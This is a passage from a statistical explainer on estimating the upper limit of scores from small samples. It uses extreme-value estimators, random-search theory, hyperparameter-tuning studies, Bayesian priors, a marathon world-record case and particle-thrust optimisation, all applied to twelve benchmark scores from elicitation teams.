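The general estimator has some strange properties in so small a sample, although it looks well behaved here. For k = 4 it does not use the scores of 73.5, 71 and 68.5, so the second-best team could have scored 69 or 77.5 without changing the result. For k = 6 it uses the weakest team's score. If that team had scored 40 instead of 52, the estimated limit would have risen by 1.5 points, but it is hard to defend treating a worse score from the weakest team as evidence that the best possible elicitation would score higher. If the best team had never entered, the other eleven scores would have given an endpoint of at most 76.4 for any k.

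How far off should one expect it to be? For the stretched Beta(1, b) distributions introduced earlier, which run from 0 to E, the averages over many sets of twelve scores can be worked out exactly:

| Shape ξ | Maximum, as a share of E | General estimator, k = 4 | General estimator, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 92% | 102% | 109% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| −0.25 | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| −0.1 | 26% | 28% | 29% |

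If the scores started at 50 instead of 0, the shares would apply to the distance from 50 to E. The estimator overshoots E for a uniform distribution and improves clearly on the highest observed score when the shape parameter is −0.5. For longer tails, it closes only a small part of the gap between the highest observed score and E, because the spacing of middling scores contains little information about the size of that gap.

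The general estimator performs better in the simulations in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, but they use far more data. They take 300 samples of 1,000 draws from each of several distributions, with shapes of −0.5 and −0.2, and compare the general estimator with the sample maximum, a moment estimator without logarithms, and a GPD fitted by maximum likelihood. Across three of the four families of distributions, the general estimator had the smallest average error in five of six cases, often by a wide margin. In one case with shape −0.2, its error was 0.041, against 0.128 for maximum likelihood and 0.231 for the sample maximum. The paper recommends the general estimator mainly for shapes above −0.5, which it considers the most common in practice.

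Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to team scores. First, each estimator used the value of k that worked best on average, which nobody can identify without knowing the true endpoint. Second, the one case that the general estimator lost is the closest to long-tailed benchmark scores, because it is the only one of the six with values between 0 and 1 and a shape of −0.2. In that case, the average error was 0.129 for the general estimator and 0.095 for maximum likelihood. The smaller error is equivalent to 9.5 points on a percentage scale, with 1,000 scores and the best k.

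The paper also found that the moment and likelihood estimates fluctuate when they use fewer than about 100 of the 1,000 draws, while the general estimator stays stable. Anyone with twelve scores is always in that range, so this stability is attractive. But the maximum is stable too, and for small k the general estimator is roughly the maximum plus a small amount.

### Intervals around the estimate

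The general estimator's main advantage is that it gives an endpoint, here 79.9, without an estimate of the shape ξ. But the analyst has to estimate ξ to calculate a margin of error, both to choose the right formula and to fill in its numbers. The error approaches a normal distribution only if ξ is below −0.5. Between −0.5 and 0, most of the error comes from the gap between the largest observed score and the true endpoint, and the error follows a skewed distribution whose form depends on ξ. At exactly −0.5, the error combines both kinds.

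When the shape ξ is between −0.5 and 0, *A general estimator for the right endpoint* gives an approximate upper confidence bound on the endpoint. With k = 5 and the earlier illustrative scale of 7 points, the 95 percent bound for the twelve scores is about 92 if ξ = −0.4 and about 103 if ξ = −0.25. The second bound doesn't rule out any possible score because it is above the cap.

The paper's example shows the same tension with much better data, the ages at death of 1,272 women who lived to at least 110. The oldest, Jeanne Calment, died at 122.4. With k = 487, the general estimator gives a limit of 122.9 years, only half a year above her age. The moment estimator gives 128.3 and maximum likelihood 135.6. The estimated shapes are −0.09 and −0.06, and at such values the observed maximum tends to fall far short of the true limit. A version of the general estimator that corrects for this gives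 131.8. The 95 percent upper bound is 133.2. The uncorrected figure of 122.9 is therefore probably too low, and reporting it alone would give a false impression of precision.

### A use in classification

*Extreme Binary Classification*, from October 2026, applies the estimator to a machine-learning problem in which a generous margin matters more than an accurate endpoint. The classifier must almost never miss a positive case, such as an aggressive cancer. A simple rule is to clear a patient only if some measurement is higher than in any known positive case. With few known cases, the next one may well exceed that maximum, so the paper raises the cut-off.

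The cut-off depends on a test of whether the shape is zero, which also comes from *A general estimator for the right endpoint*. If the test rejects zero in favour of a negative shape, the cut-off is the general endpoint estimate, with k set to about the square root of the number of positive cases. Otherwise, the method assumes an exponential tail and sets the cut-off at the maximum plus a margin of −β log(1 − Q), where β is the mean excess over the threshold and Q is a chosen confidence level.

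This was tested on two large datasets, on card fraud and corruption, and two small medical ones. Each method's score was the number of negatives it correctly cleared per positive it missed. Removing the endpoint step lowered the score by 12.6 percent overall, by 15 percent on card fraud and 8.4 percent on corruption, and made no difference on the medical data. Adding the endpoint step brought no overall improvement without another part of the method, which discards measurements whose extremes do not separate the two classes. These results support using the estimator to set safety margins, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy, since a cut-off well beyond the true endpoint still misses no positives and only reduces the number of negatives correctly cleared.

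Applied to the twelve team scores, the procedure would not use the endpoint estimator at all. The test statistic is

log 2 · [endpoint estimate − X(n−k)] / [X(n−k) − X(n−2k)] − log k − ½ log 2,

and it has to fall below −1.53 to reject a zero shape at the 1 percent level. It is 0.21 for k = 3 and −0.24 for k = 4. The method would fall back on the exponential tail, where the mean excess of 5.67 points over 68.5 and a Q of 0.9 give a margin of 13 points. The cut-off would be 91, compared with 79.3 from the endpoint formula for the same k.

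## Deriving the shape of the tail from how scores arise

Tail fits and direct estimators both give answers that depend on ξ, but twelve scores contain little information about it. People who study optimisation by random search often derive ξ from how the search produces its results instead of estimating it.

*Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions* (Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas, 2018) gives a statistical reason to derive the shape rather than estimate it. In large samples, estimating the shape multiplies the mean squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate of the endpoint by at least (1/|ξ| − 1)², which is 16 when ξ = −0.2. Like most of this literature, the paper deals with finding the minimum of a function, but the results hold for maxima with the signs reversed.

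### Why the number of settings fixes the shape

Suppose that someone picks a model's settings at random, such as the sampling temperature and the length of the prompt, and that the score changes smoothly with them. At the best combination the slope must be zero, because otherwise a small step would raise the score further. Close to it, the score therefore falls with the square of the distance, as the ground does near the top of a rounded hill. With h settings, the loss relative to the best score x* is roughly

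x* − score ≈ ½(λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₕzₕ²),

where each z is a distance from the best value and each λ measures how sharply the score curves in that direction. (If the settings interact, one can always rotate the axes until the formula has this form.)

The combinations that lose no more than d points fill an ellipsoid. Its half-width in direction j is √(2d/λⱼ), so every width grows with √d and the volume grows with (√d)ʰ = d^(h/2). In such a small region the sampling density is nearly constant, and the chance of landing there is proportional to the volume:

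Pr{score ≥ x* − d} ≈ C · d^(h/2).

In a short tail with shape ξ, the same chance is proportional to d^(−1/ξ). The two exponents must agree, so

ξ = −2/h.

The curvatures and the sampling density affect only the constant C. Getting four times closer to the best score is half as likely if one setting matters, and one-sixteenth as likely if four do.

De Haan used a result of this kind in *Estimation of the Minimum of a Function Using Order Statistics* (1981) to infer a function's lowest value from randomly chosen points. He assumed uniform sampling and a single minimum. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* later covered other sampling distributions. Zhigljavsky (1990), in *Branch and Probability Bound Methods for Global Optimization*, recommends using the theoretical exponent h/2 wherever it applies, because estimates of the exponent are accurate only in relatively large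 samples.

The exponent changes when the best value of a setting lies at the edge of its permitted range. Pepelyshev and colleagues give it as h instead of h/2 if the score is still improving in every setting at the boundary. A token budget could behave like this, since more tokens may help right up to the limit. In mixed cases, the volume calculation adds 1 to the exponent for each setting of this kind and 1/2 for each ordinary setting.

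With many settings, the theory still gives the tail's shape, but the sampled values stay far from the endpoint. In one example from Pepelyshev and colleagues, with 20 settings and a true minimum of −1, the best of 100,000 random points reached −0.744 and the fourth best −0.726. The top four values lay within 0.018 of each other, but the best was still 0.256 above the minimum, so their spacing was a poor guide to the remaining distance.

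### The noisy quadratic distribution

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, apply this argument to deep learning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training a network, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A network may have many hyperparameters, but near the best configuration the score may depend on only a few directions in the space of settings. The number of these directions, called the effective number of hyperparameters, replaces h in the formula. In all their experiments, it was lower than the number of hyperparameters they varied.

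Without noise, the scores above a threshold u then have the distribution function

F(y) = 1 − [(x* − y)/(x* − u)]^(h/2), for u ≤ y ≤ x*.

This is a GPD with endpoint x* and shape −2/h. The theory therefore gives a different derivation of the usual tail model, and it also lets us interpret the shape in terms of h.

Training the same network twice with the same hyperparameters gives different scores, because the random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data. Lourie and colleagues therefore write an observed score as Q + e, where Q follows the distribution above and e is normal noise with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation. They call the distribution of the sum the noisy quadratic. The probability that an observed score is at most y is the average of F(y − e) over the distribution of e.

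Normal noise has no upper limit, so the noisy quadratic has no endpoint. It still has the parameter x*, which is now the average score of the best configuration. That average is also the useful quantity for team scores. An ordinary GPD fit has no separate term for luck, so a lucky run counts as evidence of a better method.

The assumption about noise is easy to test. Lourie and colleagues took eight configurations of an image classifier, ranging from worst to best, and retrained each 128 times. The scores were close to normal for all but the worst configuration. Their standard deviation was larger for bad configurations and levelled off at about 0.12 percentage points as the configurations improved. The score from one run on 200 questions can have a standard deviation of three points, about 25 times as much. The theory needs small noise because otherwise lucky runs of mediocre configurations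 mix with the runs of good ones, and the top scores no longer come only from the region where the hill is quadratic.

### Three sets of 1,024 training runs

A limit theorem does not establish how close to the optimum a search must get before the formula becomes accurate. Lourie and colleagues investigated this by training 1,024 randomly chosen configurations in each of three settings. They trained Llama 33M, a small language model, on web text, varying six hyperparameters. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, an existing language model, to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate, varying five hyperparameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection, varying eight.

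The fitted distribution closely matched the better scores in all three cases and stayed within 95 percent confidence bands that assume no particular formula. The theory held for the best 44 percent of runs for Llama, 57 percent for DeBERTaV3 and 34 percent for ResNet18. These shares are large, given that the theory is exact only at the optimum. If they carried over to the twelve teams, the best four to seven scores would be usable. But in a further comparison, the shares were only 18 percent for AlexNet and 20 percent for ConvNext Tiny, two other image classifiers, which would leave two usable scores out of twelve.

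The same comparison gave an estimated h of 2 for all three image classifiers and 1 for both DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor, DeBERTa. Each group of models shared one search space, so Lourie and colleagues suggest that h depends more on which settings people vary than on the model. The corresponding shapes are −1 and −2. Both lie in or beyond the region where maximum likelihood breaks down for a noiseless tail, and the fits used a version of maximum product of spacings instead.

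The test most relevant to twelve scores used only 48 runs from each setting. The theory's best estimates of future progress were hardly better than those from a method with no theory, because both followed chance variation in the sample. The theory improved the confidence bands much more. Bands computed without it gave no useful limits for searches longer than 8 runs, while those computed with it stayed informative even beyond 48 runs and contained the true curve wherever the other bands did. This is encouraging, but each setting contributed only one sample of 48, and the researchers chose by eye the threshold above which the theory was supposed to hold. Even with four times as many runs as there are teams, the method narrowed the range of plausible outcomes but did not locate the limit.

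### Larger models have shorter tails

A follow-up dated October 22, 2026 suggests that h depends on model size after all. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained language models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters and fitted the noisy quadratic at each size. The estimate of h fell as the models grew, until it reached one. The amount of training data had much less effect on it. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss also rose with model size, from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

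As h falls to one, ξ falls to −2. The paper gives the expected distance from the optimum after M runs as proportional to M^(−2/h), which is the rate n^ξ from the previous section. Quadrupling the runs halves this distance when h = 4, and doubling them cuts it to a quarter when h = 1. If twelve random runs all score within the range where the theory holds, the best of them typically covers 94 percent of the distance from the bottom of that range to the endpoint when h = 2, and 99.7 percent when h = 1. For a large model tuned in a familiar search space, the best score so far may therefore be almost as good as the search space allows, and a sophisticated estimator would improve little on it.

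This may not apply to every large model. Lourie and colleagues note that the trend could depend on how hyperparameters are defined, and some methods define them so that their best values stay the same as models grow. They also compared the usual transformer design with an older one, called post-norm, that places its normalisation layers differently. For post-norm models, the theory held only further into the tail, and a second cluster of runs remained at a clearly worse loss even in larger models. Post-norm models also became easier to tune as they grew, but only slightly.

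### An upper bound when the shape is known

If theory supplies ξ, an upper confidence bound on the endpoint follows from two order statistics. Take the k scores above X(n−k). For a score x among them, the chance that another draw from the same tail comes closer to the endpoint is

p = [(x* − x)/(x* − X(n−k))]^(−1/ξ).

Under the model, the k values of p behave like independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The smallest belongs to the best score, X(n). All k of them exceed a number v with probability (1 − v)ᵏ, and this equals a chosen error rate α when v = 1 − α^(1/k). So with confidence 1 − α, the smallest p is at most v, which means that

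(x* − X(n))/(x* − X(n−k)) ≤ r, with r = (1 − α^(1/k))^(−ξ).

Solving for x* gives the bound:

x* ≤ X(n) + (X(n) − X(n−k)) · r/(1 − r).

The formula no longer contains the scale σ, so the analyst needs only the best score, the threshold and the shape. For the twelve scores and k = 5, the best score exceeds the threshold by 78 − 65.5 = 12.5 points. With α = 0.05, v is 0.451. If ξ = −1, r is also 0.451, and the bound is 78 + 12.5 × 0.82, or 88.3.

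| h | Shape ξ | 95% bound, k = 3 | 95% bound, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 84.3 | 81.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 94.3 | 88.3 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 104.5 | 95.8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 114.8 | 103.5 |

For h of 1 or 2, these limits are useful and tighter than any the earlier methods could justify. With four effective settings, the bound no longer rules out any possible score. The uncertainty is now in h instead of the fitted curve, and an error of one in h changes the bound by seven or eight points at k = 5.

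Zhigljavsky uses the relation in the other direction, to decide whether part of a search space could still contain something better than a given value. The same method can test whether the twelve teams' endpoint could be 90 or higher. Their best score, 78, is 12 points short of 90. If the endpoint were exactly 90, the chance of a shortfall at least this large, as a fraction of the distance from the threshold to 90, would be 0.2 percent for h = 1, 3.5 percent for h = 2 and 25 percent for h = 4. An analyst who assumes two effective settings would therefore reject 90 at the usual 5 percent level, but one who assumes four would not.

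The bound also depends on k. De Haan's original interval uses only the two best scores (k = 1). For the twelve teams it gives a bound of about 120 even if h = 1, because a single gap is weak evidence. A larger k helps only as long as the threshold stays inside the range where the quadratic approximation holds. Zhigljavsky proposes using at most five scores, and no more than a tenth of the points, and draws no inference from 15 points or fewer. Using five of twelve scores far exceeds a tenth, and twelve points are too few for any inference by his standard. The best argument for using five anyway is that Lourie and colleagues found the approximation to hold over large ranges.

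In *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, De Carvalho (2011) applies the two-score interval to six standard test functions with two settings each, running 1,000 trials at each of four sample sizes. For most of the functions, the intervals were narrow after 10,000 points. One exception was the Easom function, which is almost flat except for a small dip down to −1. The lowest of 10,000 points averaged only −0.33, and the lower limit of the 95 percent interval averaged −4.5. Even 10,000 random points can all miss the dip, which is the region that the theory describes. The two lowest values are then both close to zero, so the interval is narrow and misses the true minimum.

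### Do elicitation teams search at random?

People do not choose prompts at random, but the tail keeps its shape under some departures from random search. Teams can favour some settings over others, as long as their preferences vary smoothly and leave some chance of trying settings near the best combination. Several equally good peaks leave the exponent unchanged because their probabilities add up. Teams can also report only the best of several random tries, because taking a maximum changes neither the shape nor the endpoint.

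Learning from earlier tries is a more serious problem. A competent team changes a prompt, keeps the change if the score rises, and tries again. If it continues long enough, it ends up close to a local maximum that depends on where it started. The twelve scores then mostly reflect the heights of different local maxima, plus noise. The quadratic argument describes the shape near a single maximum, so we can't use it to infer how the heights of the maxima vary.

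Discrete choices, such as whether to give the model a code interpreter and which of a few agent frameworks to use, cause a related problem. Lourie and colleagues treat such choices as multiplying the number of peaks, and advise sampling evenly across them when there are few, but nobody arranges this for independent teams. Suppose that one team in twenty uses a tool that raises the best achievable score from 80 to 90. There is a 54 percent chance that none of the twelve teams uses it, in which case their scores come from a tail that ends at 80. The bound of 81.2 for h = 1 would then be valid for scores achieved without the tool, but too low for the highest achievable score, which is 90. If all the choices that matter are discrete, a share of teams will find the exact best combination. Apart from noise, their scores will all equal the endpoint, so there is no continuous tail from which to derive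 a shape.

A new technique goes further because it adds settings that no team could have searched before. A value of h measured in the old search space cannot be used to predict this change, as the Palisade agents that could not interact with external machines illustrate. The formula gives the limit of a given search space, but elicitation has historically consisted largely of enlarging that space.

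The estimates of 1 and 2 for h come from training hyperparameters. If h is mainly a property of the search space, as the first of the two papers suggests, it has to be measured again for prompts, tools and sampling settings. One team could do this by running a few hundred random configurations of its own system and fitting the noisy quadratic to the results. That would give a credible limit for that system, but not for the other eleven teams' systems.

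The twelve scores provide a rough check on h. When h = 1, the density rises steeply towards the endpoint, so the best scores should crowd together. Instead, the best two are 4.5 points apart, which is 36 percent of the distance from the threshold of 65.5 to the best score. Without noise, a gap at least that large would occur in about 5 percent of samples if h = 1, 17 percent if h = 2 and 33 percent if h = 4. Luck on 200 questions could account for much of the gap, so this does not refute h = 1. But h = 1, which would give the tightest bound, also fits these scores worst, so an analyst who adopts it needs a reason from outside the data.

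## Steadying the estimate with prior distributions

A bound that assumes a known shape is only as reliable as the reason for choosing that shape, and nobody knows whether h is one, two or four for team scores. Bayesian statistics lets an analyst include this uncertainty in the estimate. To get the posterior distribution, the analyst multiplies a prior distribution for the unknown quantities by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1.

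Using a prior is most appealing when there are few scores and outside knowledge is available. Some fits to the twelve scores put the endpoint below 78, a score that a team has already reached, or above the cap. A prior can rule out both kinds of estimate and can also incorporate what is known from similar tails.

Another argument for using a prior is that the resulting posterior can show asymmetric uncertainty. The endpoint cannot be below the best observed score but may be far above it, so a symmetric standard error is misleading. Mabe and Smith (2025), in *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, prefer a posterior for the fastest possible marathon time for this reason.

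### A flat prior on the endpoint

Before looking at the five scores above 65.5, we assume that every endpoint between 78 and 100 is equally probable. Extending the prior below 78 would not change the posterior, because endpoints there have a likelihood of zero. The distance E from the threshold to the endpoint therefore lies between 12.5 and 34.5 points. For now, we hold the shape fixed.

With ξ = −1, each excess has density 1/E, so the likelihood is E⁻⁵. An endpoint of 78 is 160 times as probable as one of 100, and the posterior falls steeply from its peak at the best score. With ξ = −½, an excess y has density (2/E)(1 − y/E). The likelihood is zero at 78, peaks near 82 and then declines slowly. An endpoint of 82 is only seven times as probable as one of 100.

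| | Median endpoint | 95th percentile | Probability above 100 without the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 89.0 | 98.9 | – |
| ξ = −1 | 80.3 | 90.1 | 2% |
| ξ = −½ | 85.1 | 96.7 | 12% |
| ξ = −¼ | 92.3 | 99.2 | 54% |

The posterior for ξ = −½ is as lopsided as expected. Its 5th percentile, 79.5, is less than six points below the median, while its 95th percentile is almost twelve points above the median.

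With ξ = −1, most of this result comes from the scores. They lower the median by about nine points, and the cut-off at 100 hardly matters, since without it the 95th percentile would be 91.9. With ξ = −½, the scores still lower the median by four points, but the upper end of the posterior mostly reflects the cut-off. Removing it raises the 95th percentile from 96.7 to 110.7, so a reported "95 percent confidence that the limit is below 97" would mainly reflect the fact that percentages stop at 100. With ξ = −¼, the scores raise the median instead, because a tail that thins out so early makes it unlikely that a team would get close to the endpoint.

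The shape therefore matters more than anything else in the table, and the five scores barely help to choose it. If the three shapes start with equal probabilities, the scores change these to 22 percent for −1, 41 percent for −½ and 37 percent for −¼. Averaged over all three shapes, the posterior has a median of 86.7 and a 95th percentile of 98.2, compared with 89.0 and 98.9 for the prior. If the analyst is unsure of the shape, the scores above the threshold add very little to what the limits of 78 and 100 already imply.

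Outside knowledge about the benchmark can improve the estimate more than a better statistical method can. If an audit of the answer keys found that the scoring ceiling was 97, the prior could end at 97 instead of 100. With ξ = −½, this would lower the 95th percentile by about two points, to 94.6, but hardly change the median.

All these figures ignore luck in individual runs. If luck lifted the best score to 78, the endpoint of the methods' average scores may lie below 78, and a prior that starts at 78 would then exclude the true endpoint.

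### Flat is not neutral

Even a flat prior expresses an opinion, because whether it is flat depends on how one writes the unknown quantity. In the earlier illustration, with σ fixed at 7 points, endpoints from 78 to 100 correspond to shapes from −0.56 to −0.20. A prior that is flat over those shapes puts half of its probability on endpoints below 83.9, whereas a prior that is flat over the endpoints puts half below 89.

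Extreme-value analysts commonly use a prior that is flat in the shape and in the logarithm of the scale. For a fixed shape, this makes the prior for the endpoint proportional to 1/E, which favours nearer endpoints. With ξ = −1 and no cut-off, the 95th percentile of the endpoint's posterior is 88.3, which equals the upper confidence bound that the previous section derived from order statistics. That bound needed no prior, so the agreement offers some reassurance to readers who distrust Bayesian methods. A flat prior on the endpoint gives 91.9 under the same conditions, so the choice between two "flat" priors moves the bound by about 3.6 points even when the shape is known.

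### Priors for the shape

Because the estimate depends so much on the shape, the shape is the natural parameter to inform with outside knowledge. In 2000 the hydrologists Martins and Stedinger proposed giving it a prior based on earlier analyses of similar data. They drew on experience with floods and other hydrological records, and confined the shape to values between −½ and ½. That range would suit team scores badly, because the moment fits to the twelve scores all gave shapes below −½. The theory of random search also gives shapes below −½ when fewer than four settings matter.

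Mabe and Smith adapted the idea to running. They restricted the shape parameter ξ to values between −1 and 0 and gave it a prior density proportional to |ξ|⁴(1 − |ξ|)⁴. This is a beta distribution that peaks at −½ and has a standard deviation of 0.15. It excludes heavy tails and tails that stop more abruptly than a uniform distribution's, and it gives little weight to values near either limit.

Another option is a prior that shrinks the shape towards zero, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The rationale is that a shape of zero gives an exponential tail, which is the simplest model, so any departure from it should need support from the data. This is often reasonable for weather; Mabe and Smith give −0.1 as a typical shape for temperature extremes. It is an odd default for a capped score, because it favours endpoints far above the threshold and only the cut-off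 at 100 limits them.

The choice between these two priors would determine the result of analysing the twelve scores. The beta prior favours −½ over −¼ by about three to one, while the normal prior favours −¼ by about ten to one. With a flat prior on the endpoint, the five scores themselves favour −½ by only 1.1 to one.

Some statisticians would rather derive the prior from a formal rule than from anyone's experience. The best-known rule, due to Harold Jeffreys, uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves on average and so how precisely an observation pins down the parameters. The prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant, and rewriting the parameters doesn't change the result. Northrop and Attalides (2015), in *Posterior propriety in Bayesian extreme value analyses using reference priors*, give the Jeffreys prior for the GPD as

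1 / [σ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ)], for ξ > −½.

The formula applies only to shapes above −½ because the Fisher information does not exist at or below that value, for the same reason that the usual theory of maximum likelihood fails there. This supposedly neutral prior therefore gives zero probability to every shape of −½ or below, which rules out a short, abrupt tail before anyone has seen the scores. Its density grows without limit as the shape approaches −½ from above.

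Reference priors come from a more elaborate rule and are designed to add as little information as possible about the parameters that matter most. Zhang and Shaby derived several for the GEV in *Reference priors for the generalized extreme value distribution* (2023). The prior depends on how the analyst ranks location, scale and shape by importance, and some rankings do not lead to a usable posterior at any sample size. They also derived a prior for analysts who care most about a return level. Mabe and Smith point out that this approach also starts from the Fisher information, so it cannot help when the shape is below −½.

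One also cannot rely on the data to outweigh the prior. Zhang and Shaby (2021), in *Asymptotic posterior normality of the generalized extreme value distribution*, proved that the posterior for the GEV approaches a normal distribution in large samples, despite the model's irregular likelihood. A posterior based on a dozen scores is far from that limit.

### When the posterior does not exist

A prior that is flat over an infinite range is improper: its total is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. Often this does no harm, because multiplying by the likelihood makes the total finite. If the total stays infinite, the posterior is improper too, and any median or percentile computed from it is meaningless. Northrop and Attalides warn that software may give no sign of the problem. Analysts usually draw random samples from the posterior, and these can look reasonable even when the posterior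 is improper.

A prior that is flat in the shape and in the logarithm of the scale gives a proper posterior for the GPD if there are at least three excesses. For the GEV, a prior that is also flat in the location gives a proper posterior with at least four maxima. The Jeffreys prior gives a proper posterior for the GPD but never for the GEV, because it puts too much weight on very heavy tails. This reverses the usual pattern in statistics, where flat priors tend to give improper posteriors and the Jeffreys prior rarely does.

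A third rule, the maximal data information prior, fails for both models at every sample size. For the GPD it is proportional to e^(−ξ)/σ, which grows without limit as the shape ξ becomes more negative. Northrop and Attalides fix this by excluding shapes below −1, where the density would rise towards the endpoint.

Their proof also shows that a single score above the threshold gives no information about the shape if the prior is flat in the logarithm of the scale. Averaging the likelihood of one excess over all possible scales gives the same value for every shape, so the posterior for the shape is identical to its prior. The analyst can learn about the shape only from the spacing between several scores.

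A flat prior on the endpoint doesn't give a valid posterior if it extends to infinity and the shape also has a flat prior reaching up to zero. As the endpoint E increases, the GPD can approach an exponential tail, which fits the scores reasonably well. The likelihood averaged over the shapes therefore falls only in proportion to 1/E, and its integral over E is infinite for any number of scores. For benchmark scores, cutting the prior off at 100 makes the integral finite, so the prior can be used.

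### Ten fastest women in 25 Chicago marathons

Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya won the Chicago Marathon in October 2024 in 2:09:56. She was the first woman to run a marathon in under 2 hours 10 minutes, and she beat the world record by almost two minutes. Some commentators suspected doping. Mabe and Smith asked how surprising the time was, given earlier results from the same race.

They took the ten best women's times from each of the 25 races between 1998 and 2023 (there was no race in 2020). They fitted the model for the r largest values in each block, with the signs reversed because low times are better, so the endpoint is the fastest possible time. Times had clearly improved over the years, so they compared three versions of the model. One had no trend, one let the location fall along a straight line, and one let the line bend after 2016, just before shoes with carbon plates arrived. The probabilities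 come from posteriors with flat priors, which they computed for the two versions with a trend:

| Trend | ξ (standard error) | Estimated limit for 2024 | Probability that the limit is under 2:10 | Probability that the 2024 winner runs under 2:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.511 (0.037) | 2:13:09 | – | – |
| Straight line | −0.578 (0.041) | 2:12:33 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| Bend after 2016 | −0.617 (0.047) | 2:07:15 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

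With 250 times, the shape parameter is no longer the main source of uncertainty. All three estimates of it are below −½, with small standard errors. For the straight-line model, the posterior for the shape has a median of −0.562, with 95 percent of its probability between −0.644 and −0.478.

To see how much the prior mattered, Mabe and Smith replaced the flat prior for the shape with their beta prior and recomputed the probability of a winning time under 2:10. It stayed at 0.011 for the straight line and fell from 0.25 to 0.236 for the bend. They repeated the comparison for other starting years and for 5, 15 and 20 runners per race, and no probability changed by more than 0.04.

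This test was fairly undemanding. The beta prior peaks at −½, close to the shape estimated with the flat prior. Mabe and Smith mention that some other beta priors changed the probabilities considerably, but they set these aside because using a prior that contradicts the data seemed unrealistic. They also report the comparison only for the winning time, which is less sensitive than the endpoint. Still, 250 observations limit how much a reasonable prior can change the results, which five observations would not do.

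Replacing the straight-line trend with one that bends after 2016, by contrast, raised the probability of a limit under 2:10 from 0.034 to 0.98. With the straight line, times improve by about 0.2 minutes a year. With the bend, they improve by 1.6 minutes a year after 2016, which adds up to 11 minutes by 2024. A likelihood ratio test gave strong evidence for the bend (p = 0.00006), but a bend after 2010 fitted better still and lowers the probability to 0.47. Mabe and Smith were uneasy about the 2016 version because its posterior stretches almost to the men's world record, which was 2:00:35 when they wrote. Sabastian Sawe has since lowered the record to 1:59:30, according to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026).

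A later race gives a rough check on the two trends. World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026) reports that Hawi Feysa won in Chicago in October 2026 in 2:13:33. Carrying the 2016 version's point estimates forward to that year gives a median winning time of about 2:07:40 and a 4 percent chance of a time at least as slow as Feysa's. The straight line gives a median of about 2:16:25 and a 10 percent chance of a time at least as fast as hers. Her time falls between the two medians and fits neither forecast well, although weather and the choice of entrants can easily change a single winning time by minutes.

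For elicitation teams, the equivalent of the trend is improvement in methods between the first team's attempt and the last. Twelve undated scores contain no information about that improvement, so calculating a posterior for the endpoint from them means assuming that methods did not improve.

### The runner's ban

Mabe and Smith concluded in January 2025 that the performance alone gave no reason to suspect drug use. Chepngetich had never failed a test at that point, but her sample of 14 March 2025 contained an estimated 3,800 nanograms per millilitre of hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that athletes can use to hide other drugs. Laboratories report anything above 20. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2025) announced a three-year ban. She eventually explained that she had taken her housemaid's medicine, which the unit found hardly credible.

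The unit let her earlier results stand but said it would keep investigating suspicious material from her phone. Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, shared the public's frustration that the record survived, according to Citizen Digital's *Coe shares 'frustration' over marathon record despite Chepngetich's doping ban*. The record still stood in October 2026 (Price, 2026, *2hr 9min 56sec marathon record still stands after Ruth Chepng Etiych's three-year ban*).

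The ban does not refute the analysis, since the sample was taken five months after the race. But the analysis could not have cleared her either, because, as Mabe and Smith say, this kind of analysis can never prove or disprove drug use. Judging whether a fast time points to doping would require comparing how often doped and clean runners run such times. The model only describes how often the women in the past results run them, and if some of those women had doped, their times would have moved the estimated limit too. Similarly, a tail model might show that a benchmark score of 90 is plausible, but not whether the team achieved it by training on the test questions.

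### Bounds from repeated optimiser runs

*A thrust to trust minimum thrust* (Cacciari, 2025) applies a prior on the endpoint to a problem more like the twelve teams', because every attempt aims at the same fixed maximum. In particle physics, thrust measures how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. It equals 1 if they all fly along a single line and approaches ½ if very many particles spread evenly in all directions. The task is to find the lowest possible thrust for a given number of particles N, or equivalently the highest value of 1 minus the thrust.

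Exact answers in three dimensions exist only for small N. For the rest, Cacciari ran optimisers that search partly at random, usually a few hundred times for each N. If many runs reached the same best value, it was probably the true maximum. For larger N, the runs ended at different values, and Cacciari treated these as draws from a GEV with a negative shape parameter.

The prior for the endpoint was half of a bell curve, starting at the best value found and extending upward. The location and scale had normal priors centred on the mean and standard deviation of the runs, and the shape was calculated from the endpoint, location and scale. Placing the prior on the endpoint instead of the shape gave largely the same results and made the computation converge faster. However, this procedure uses the runs both to set the priors and in the likelihood, which tends to make the posterior too narrow.

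For 13 particles, the best of 500 runs reached 0.4898755, and the posterior probability that the maximum was below 0.489926 was 95 percent. To check bounds like this, Cacciari applied the method to four problems with known answers, using 400 or 500 runs in which the search fell short of the true maximum. The true maximum exceeded the 95 percent bound in two of the four cases. If the bounds were reliable, two or more such failures would occur about 1.4 percent of the time. A 99.7 percent bound held in all four cases, once by a very small margin.

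One likely cause is that the runs don't behave like independent draws from a smooth distribution. Cacciari notes that many of the runs may end up in the same few deep local optima, but ignores this for simplicity. The same difficulty arises when elicitation teams improve their prompts step by step.

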